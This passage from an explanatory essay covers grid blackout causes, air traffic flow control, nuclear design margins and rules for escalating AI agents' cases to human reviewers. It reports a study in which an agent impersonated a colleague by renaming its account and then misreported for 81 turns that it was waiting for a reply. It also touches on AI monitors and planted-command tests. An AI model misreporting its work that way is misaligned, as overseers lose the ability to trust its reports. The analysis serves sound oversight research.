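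Scheduling enough plants would not have guaranteed enough voltage control. According to Red Eléctrica's data, almost all the thermal plants absorbed too little reactive power at some point that morning. One in the south showed no clear response to voltage, although it had responded properly during an earlier surge. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* describes this underperformance as perhaps critical.

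Some of the automatic protection may also have acted too soon. At Granada, it disconnected the plants when it measured about 243 kV on the lower-voltage side of a transformer. At the transformer's standard ratio, that would mean about 440 kV on the main grid, but Red Eléctrica measured only 424 kV there. The transformer may still have been adjusted for the lower voltages of a few minutes earlier. Its owner said the protection had worked correctly, but had no exact record of the transformer's settings. The protection also appears to have acted immediately, although the rules required some of the plants behind it to ride out brief surges.

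Events after the blackout support the view that planning and settings mattered. Red Eléctrica began scheduling more plants to control voltage and requiring solar plants to change their output more gradually. One company told the committee that voltage had since become steadier, even on days with similar amounts of solar and conventional generation. The more gradual changes in output could explain this, but so could plants taking more care to meet their obligations.

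The evidence therefore points more to inadequate preparation than to slow operators. People had made the relevant choices hours or years earlier, when they scheduled plants, set voltage limits and adjusted protective equipment. They had time to review those choices, but more time would not have helped unless someone had tested whether plants responded to voltage and stayed connected when they should.

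### What the panel wants to automate

The panel recommends that grid operators automate their shunt reactors and that wind and solar plants adjust their reactive power in response to voltage wherever possible. It also wants Spain to keep its main grid between 380 and 420 kV, and grid operators to check the settings of plants' protective equipment. Enlit reports that the panel wants alarms and reserves that account for rapid rises in voltage. Science Media Centre Spain quotes ENTSO-E's chair, Damián Cortinas, as saying of the technology that "it's something we've been able to do for decades."

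Automatic reactors would be close to what Bainbridge proposed in 1983 for failures that develop within seconds, but they would need careful tuning. On 28 April they would have had to ignore voltage swings that repeated every few seconds and still respond within the final minute. Averaging the voltage over about 15 seconds might achieve both, though engineers would have to test this against many other kinds of disturbance. Spain has also begun to install equipment that adjusts reactive power gradually, which avoids the all-or-nothing choice that operators faced with reactors.

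The blackout also shows the risks of automation. Automatic equipment disconnected power plants and customers faster than anyone could judge whether it was helping. Each plant's protection responded to the voltage at its own site, regardless of the effect on other plants.

### The dispute over responsibility

The parties broadly agree that high voltage and disconnections made each other worse, but they disagree about who failed to prevent this. Red Eléctrica (2025) said in June that its reactors had worked correctly but could not replace the continuous voltage control that some power plants were obliged to provide. In October, Red Eléctrica (2025) added that the first plants had disconnected while voltage on the main grid was within limits, and that its planning always assumed plants would meet their obligations.

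The thermal plants' owners told the government's committee that the plants had behaved as usual. Consultants and the research institute INESC TEC (2025), using data from members of the generators' association AELEC, said that a fuller analysis would need information that only Red Eléctrica had. In a statement published by Strategic Energy (2025), industry associations pointed out that the law had not allowed renewable plants to take part in voltage control. The government's report makes the same point, although these plants had had the necessary technology for years.

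The government's committee criticised both the grid operator and the power plants. It found that Red Eléctrica, the operator, had scheduled too little voltage control, that thermal plants had provided less than expected and that some plants had probably disconnected too early. The government also has a stake in the argument, because public authorities wrote the rules that kept renewable plants from helping to control voltage.

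Those rules make blame harder to assign. Thermal plants had to meet their reactive power target at least 75% of the time, so a plant could comply and still do nothing useful in the minute when reactive power was most needed. The panel found that some plants missed even this target. It also found that missing it had no economic consequences and that the rules did not specify how plants should respond to rapid changes.

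Missing records are another obstacle. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that some Spanish companies had still not supplied all the data the panel needed when it finished its first report in October 2025. The panel's final report deliberately leaves questions of liability to national authorities. In March 2026, Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, said in its *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* that the system had rules and mechanisms to secure supply at the time of the blackout. The CNMC's own investigation was still open.

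## Designs that fit the work to the people available

Some industries plan for times when people can't keep up, such as the last 20 seconds before Spain's blackout. Air traffic managers delay flights until controllers can handle them. Nuclear engineers design plants to get through the first minutes of an accident without help from staff. Companies that use AI can let it handle most cases alone and send selected ones to people.

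### Holding aircraft on the ground

A sector is a block of airspace that one controller or a small team looks after. An international rule, quoted in CANSO's *Long Range Air Traffic Flow Management Concept White Paper* (2022), requires countries to manage the flow of traffic wherever it sometimes exceeds the capacity that the control service has declared. EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation, does this in Europe. When too many flights plan to cross a sector, EUROCONTROL delays some of them before take-off, as its *Monthly Briefing July 2025* (2025) explains.

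EUROCONTROL's *ATFCM Operations Manual* (2025) describes the process:

1. EUROCONTROL consults local traffic managers and sets a limit, for example 28 flights an hour for four hours.
2. Software turns the limit into a list of 112 slots, about two minutes apart.
3. The software gives each flight a slot, mostly in the order in which flights would have reached the sector.
4. It works back from the slot to a take-off time, which it sends to the airline and the control tower two hours before the flight is due to leave its stand.
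5. Every minute, it looks for earlier slots that have become free.

A flight that crosses several restricted sectors gets the longest of their delays. The limit is approximate, because a flight may take off up to five minutes before its assigned time or ten minutes after it, according to LVNL (2024), the Dutch air traffic control organisation. That 15-minute window covers seven slots, so aircraft can still bunch together, and a sensible limit leaves some slack for this.

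The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) included a table listing a sector's capacity as five aircraft if the sector took three minutes to cross, ten if it took six minutes and 18 if it took 12 minutes or more. Up to 11 minutes, the capacities match the crossing time divided by 36 seconds, which is Olsen and Wood's fan-out formula with 36 seconds of attention per aircraft.

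Crossing time is a crude measure of work, since ten aircraft on parallel paths need less attention than ten on intersecting paths. Afshar et al. (2016) note criticism that the calculation was too simple. The FAA later replaced the table with a model of controllers' workload (FAA, *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters*). FAA's *Monitor Alert Parameter*, which contains the current rules, also allows staff to lower a sector's figure during storms or equipment failures. The American figure triggers an alert rather than automatically capping traffic. Software compares it with the traffic expected up to two and a half hours ahead, and staff decide whether to restrict flights.

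The system works because airlines file flight plans in advance, so managers can see a surge coming, and because aircraft can wait safely while parked. Waymo's cars lacked that second advantage in the San Francisco blackout because they waited in the road.

Airlines can ask EUROCONTROL's staff for a better slot, which creates a queue of requests to review. Software rejects some of them, such as those that arrive more than an hour before the flight is due to leave. If the queue gets too long, the duty manager can get approval to reject requests from flights with short delays too, by default those under ten minutes. An airline can exempt a request from automatic rejection by marking it as critical, but only for 5% of its restricted flights, with a minimum of one and a maximum of 20. Without that limit, airlines would have little reason not to mark every request. People who supervise many AI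 agents could similarly limit how many requests the agents can mark as urgent.

### What the delays cost

EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview 2025* (2026) reports that flow management delayed Europe's 11.1 million flights in 2025 by an average of 2.4 minutes. Restrictions along the route, rather than at airports, accounted for 1.7 minutes per flight, against a target of 0.9. Shortages of capacity and staff caused 58% of that en-route delay, or about one minute per flight.

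Delays rise sharply when traffic is heavy or controllers are absent. In July 2025 the average delay was 4.9 minutes. EUROCONTROL's *Special #FlashBriefing* (2025) reports that delays on 3 July, during industrial action in France, totalled more than 300,000 minutes, about four times the daily average for the year. Delays continued in June 2026, when they totalled 3.1 million minutes, or nearly three minutes per flight, according to EUROCONTROL's *Network Operations Report* (2026).

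EUROCONTROL's *Performance Review Report 2024* puts the cost of that year's delays to airlines and other airspace users at about €2.8 billion, far more than they saved from pressure on air traffic control costs. So hiring too few controllers was a false economy, at least for the airlines. They could see the cost because someone recorded every minute of delay. When an organisation lets its reviewers rush instead of accepting delays, the errors they miss may not show up in any report.

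### Thirty minutes without operators

Nuclear plant operators can't postpone a burst pipe the way an air traffic controller can postpone a flight. Before a plant opens, engineers calculate how it would respond to a long list of faults. They "credit" equipment when they assume in the calculation that it will work. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) allows them to credit equipment during a hazard such as an earthquake or flood only if it is qualified for that hazard or protected from it.

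Engineers commonly treat reactor operators with similar caution. They do not count on any operator action in the first minutes after a fault, often the first 30, so automatic systems must keep the reactor safe alone during that time. Eskom's *Koeberg Accident Analysis Manual* (2024), for a South African nuclear plant, covers operator actions among the assumptions of an accident analysis.

The time allowed varies between countries. Germany's KTA 3501 standard bars a plant from depending on manual protective action in the first 30 minutes. British regulators expect safety systems to start automatically for faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes. European utilities' shared requirements for new plants allow 30 minutes for actions in the control room and an hour for actions elsewhere in the plant. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 gives operators more time for rarer accidents and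 adds time for each action they have to take.

The rule doesn't stop operators from acting early, which can be a weakness. At Three Mile Island, operators cut back the emergency cooling within minutes of its automatic start. An analysis that ignores operators' helpful actions can still be too optimistic if it also ignores their harmful ones.

The same test would be useful outside nuclear power. Knight Capital could have asked how much a faulty program might lose if nobody intervened for 30 minutes. At the average rate of its actual losses, it would have lost about $300 million, which would have been a strong reason to connect its pre-trade limits. Waymo could have asked what its cars would do at dark traffic lights if no remote agent answered for 30 minutes.

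Engineers can apply the test only to faults they have thought of, and they need an automatic response that is safe for the whole system. In Spain, disconnecting when the voltage was high was safe for each power plant but made things worse for the grid.

### When a case should go to a person

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, treats the oversight of AI agents as a problem of allocating attention. A simple rule for this is to escalate a case when the expected cost of an error is greater than the cost of a review:

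chance of error × cost of an error > cost of a review.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, express the same rule as a threshold. The system should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least

1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error).

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%.

Suppose an AI agent handles 200 customer requests an hour. A reviewer can check ten an hour, at a cost of $6 each.

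| Request | Number an hour | Chance of error | Cost of an error | Expected cost without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small refund | 150 | 1% | $100 | $1 |
| Address change | 30 | 5% | $200 | $10 |
| Large refund | 15 | 4% | $1,000 | $40 |
| Contract change | 5 | 10% | $2,000 | $200 |

The rule escalates everything except small refunds, which creates 50 reviews an hour, enough work for five reviewers. A firm with only one reviewer needs a cap of ten reviews an hour. All reviews take equally long here, so the reviewer should check the five contract changes and five of the large refunds. If review catches every error, this prevents expected losses of $1,200 an hour. The other ten large refunds and the 30 address changes go through unchecked, with expected losses of $700 an hour.

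By the same calculation, a second reviewer would check the remaining large refunds and prevent $400 of losses an hour, and the reviews would cost $60. Each of the next three reviewers would prevent $100 of losses an hour at the same cost. If the firm can't hire anyone, it could slow the agent down, as air traffic managers slow departures. In practice, the cap should be a little below ten to keep waits short.

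The rule as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju state it assumes that every escalated case is resolved correctly. Real reviewers miss some errors, so the firm has to multiply the expected saving by the share they catch. If they catch half, checking an address change saves $5 but costs $6, so it is no longer worthwhile. If they catch only 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, checking a large refund saves $5.44, which is also less than it costs, and only contract changes are worth reviewing. Turan's simulation also supports escalating only some cases, but there the reason is that reviewers get tired, while here it is that reviews that miss many errors can cost more than they save.

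### Do AI models know when to ask?

The rule also depends on a good estimate of the chance of error, and often the only estimate is the AI system's own. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on predicting recorded human decisions, such as whether guests cancelled hotel bookings and whether lenders approved loans. With each case, they gave the model a rule of thumb and how often it held, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

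A model's implicit threshold is the rule of thumb's accuracy at which the model escalated half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 81% for the larger of two Qwen models and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. Two other models had thresholds over 100%, so on the fitted trend they would escalate most cases even if the rule of thumb were always right. Neither size nor maker predicted the threshold. GPT-5-nano is from the same family as GPT-5-mini but had a threshold of 91%.

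A firm that switched from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5-nano could therefore sharply increase its reviewers' workload, even if the two models were equally accurate. Stronger models have since appeared, so these figures are weak evidence about today's best systems, but they are a good reason to measure a model's threshold before relying on it.

Without the rule of thumb, the models had to estimate their own accuracy, and they were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 percentage points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on some decisions about toxic comments.

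Telling GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as a review raised its share of correct escalation decisions from 65% to 76%, and more reasoning raised it to 87%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained a small Qwen model to calculate the expected cost, and it then made almost no mistakes when given the accuracy figure. Without that figure, it generated one and its score fell to about 84%, because the training had taught it to apply the rule but not to recognise its own errors.

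### Equal accuracy, unequal amounts of review

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human review a system needs to reach a required reliability. Sixteen AI systems answered 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and gave their confidence in each answer. Answers with confidence below a threshold would go to a clinician. The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

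Alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that people and AI together would be right at least 76% of the time required human review of 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 was better at giving its wrong answers lower confidence.

The exact gap can mislead because confidence scores come in steps, so a system often has to send more cases to people than the target requires. Both of these systems overshot the target, with estimated reliabilities of 82.8% and 85.6%. The comparison between Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 is also misleading. They were equally accurate, and Qwen ranked its answers better, yet it needed almost twice as much review to meet the target. Across all 16 systems, however, accuracy had almost no correlation with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is stronger evidence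 that a firm should test both.

No clinicians took part in the review. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. *Introducing READY*, by Xue, Chatrath and Zhu, points out that this assumed accuracy also limits how well the whole arrangement can perform. Real reviewers might do worse, particularly if they see the AI's answer first, as Dratsch's radiologists did, because the AI is wrong more often on escalated cases than on the rest. If clinicians were right on only 75% of escalated cases, Sonnet 5 would still meet the 76% target, but GPT-5.4 would not.

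When a system is confident in a wrong answer, the error never reaches the reviewer, so better reviewers would not catch it. The published figures imply that about 16% of the answers Sonnet 5 did not send to a person were wrong (roughly 43 of 264), as were about 22% of GPT-5.4's (50 of 228). Some systems' confidence scores hardly varied between answers. Google's Gemini models gave 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, and one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could meet the target only by sending every case to a person.

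### When the person takes over too late

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that tested escalation with real customers at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. It studied 647 customer service workers on Alibaba's Taobao shopping platform in August 2024. About half supervised an AI agent that handled some standard enquiries, and dealt with their other chats themselves. The rest worked without the agent.

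People took over from the agent in 65% of its 11,069 chats. An algorithm escalated a chat when the problem was beyond the agent's abilities (a technical escalation) or when the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful (an emotional one). Workers could also step in on their own initiative. Wang and colleagues compared these chats with similar ones that people had handled from the start.

| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Customers who came back within a week | Rating out of 5 |
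|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 9% | +41% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in | 12% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 35% | −65% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Human takeover preserved quality when the agent met a problem it couldn't solve, but not when the customer was already upset. In these emotional escalations, which also tended to come later in the chat, workers replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers tried less hard because they thought the conversation could no longer be saved.

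This explanation is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates how badly takeover worked. The researchers matched chats on features such as the type of enquiry and the customer's history. Many customers in the matched chats were probably never upset, and upset customers tend to give low ratings no matter who helps them. The experiment randomized which workers used the agent but not when takeover happened. A better test would escalate some chats at the first sign of frustration and others a few messages later.

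If people took over earlier, they would also take over more often, and they already handled nearly two-thirds of the agent's chats. Even so, chats of the kind the agent could handle were 17% shorter on average. Workers with the agent also got slightly higher ratings on their other chats, apparently because the workers switched away from those chats less often.

Customers whose chats nobody escalated gave ratings almost as low as upset customers did, though they were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Wang and colleagues think these customers disliked the agent's style. The algorithm did not flag their chats, so no worker had a chance to put things right.

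### Having another machine check

A second AI model can check every case to catch confident errors, as the classifier in Claude Code does. A machine reviewer doesn't tire, and a firm can run more copies when the work increases. But the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the system it checks, especially if both were trained on similar data or read the same misleading document.

Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, and a second model catches 80% of errors in tests. If it also catches 80% of these 50, 10 get through. But if 30 of them come from a blind spot both models share, the second model catches only 16 of the other 20, and 34 get through. To find out how many the second model would catch, the firm has to test it on errors the first one actually makes. Asking the same model again is unlikely to help much, as Long and colleagues found in the beer game.

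How well the second model can check the work also depends on what it sees. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for some information. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who read only those reports would have found nothing wrong, but checking the staff directory could have exposed the problem.

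That case is not unusual. In 72% of the 95 failed runs they analysed, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. They judge that an independent checker reading the unused evidence could have caught many of the errors. This is encouraging but untested. An AI model did the analysis knowing that each run had failed, which a checker wouldn't know during a run. A sample of failures also can't show how often a checker would raise false alarms on successful runs.

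### Testing reviewers with planted errors

All these calculations depend on how many errors reviewers catch, which an organisation can measure by planting known errors. Airports do this with the fictitious weapons in their X-ray images. The software records whether the screener reports each one, then reveals that it was not real.

Measuring a detection rate precisely takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 16 out of 20, the best estimate of the rate is 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. With 160 out of 200, the range narrows to between 74% and 85%. A reviewer who checks 80 decisions a day, 2% of them planted, would take about 13 working days to see 20 planted errors and about six months to see 200. A team of ten would see 200 in about 13 working days, so a firm can measure a team's detection rate much sooner than an individual's.

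The catch rate for planted errors also gives an estimate of how many real errors get through. If reviewers catch 80% of planted errors and stopped 12 real ones last month, about 15 real errors reached them and about three got past. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The firm also has to keep planting errors, because Becker's experiment suggests that frequent targets themselves keep people alert. It also needs a reliable way to stop a planted error from taking effect if a reviewer approves it.

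Planting errors among the cases reviewers see doesn't test the step that selects those cases. Airports test the whole checkpoint separately by having undercover staff try to carry forbidden items through it. In 2015 ABC News reported that screeners at American airports had failed to stop Department of Homeland Security investigators in 67 of 70 such tests. A screener could do well on projected images and still miss an item strapped to a passenger's body, because it never appears in the X-ray of the bags.

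A firm could plant 100 errors before its AI system decides what to escalate. If the system escalates 60 of them and reviewers catch 48, the reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see, but the whole arrangement catches only 48%. Adding reviewers would do little to catch the 40 errors that the system didn't escalate.

Random checks on unescalated cases can reveal errors that nobody thought to plant. If people examine 300 such cases and find nothing wrong, the error rate among all unescalated cases is probably below 1%. But a system that handles 10,000 cases a day without review could still make nearly 100 errors a day, which may be too many.

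Regular tests also show when an escalation rule needs to change. In the earlier example, checking an address change saves $8 if reviewers catch 80% of errors, but only $5 if they catch 50%. Each review costs $6, so at the lower rate the firm should either improve the reviews or stop escalating address changes and protect customers another way, such as by sending a confirmation to the old address.
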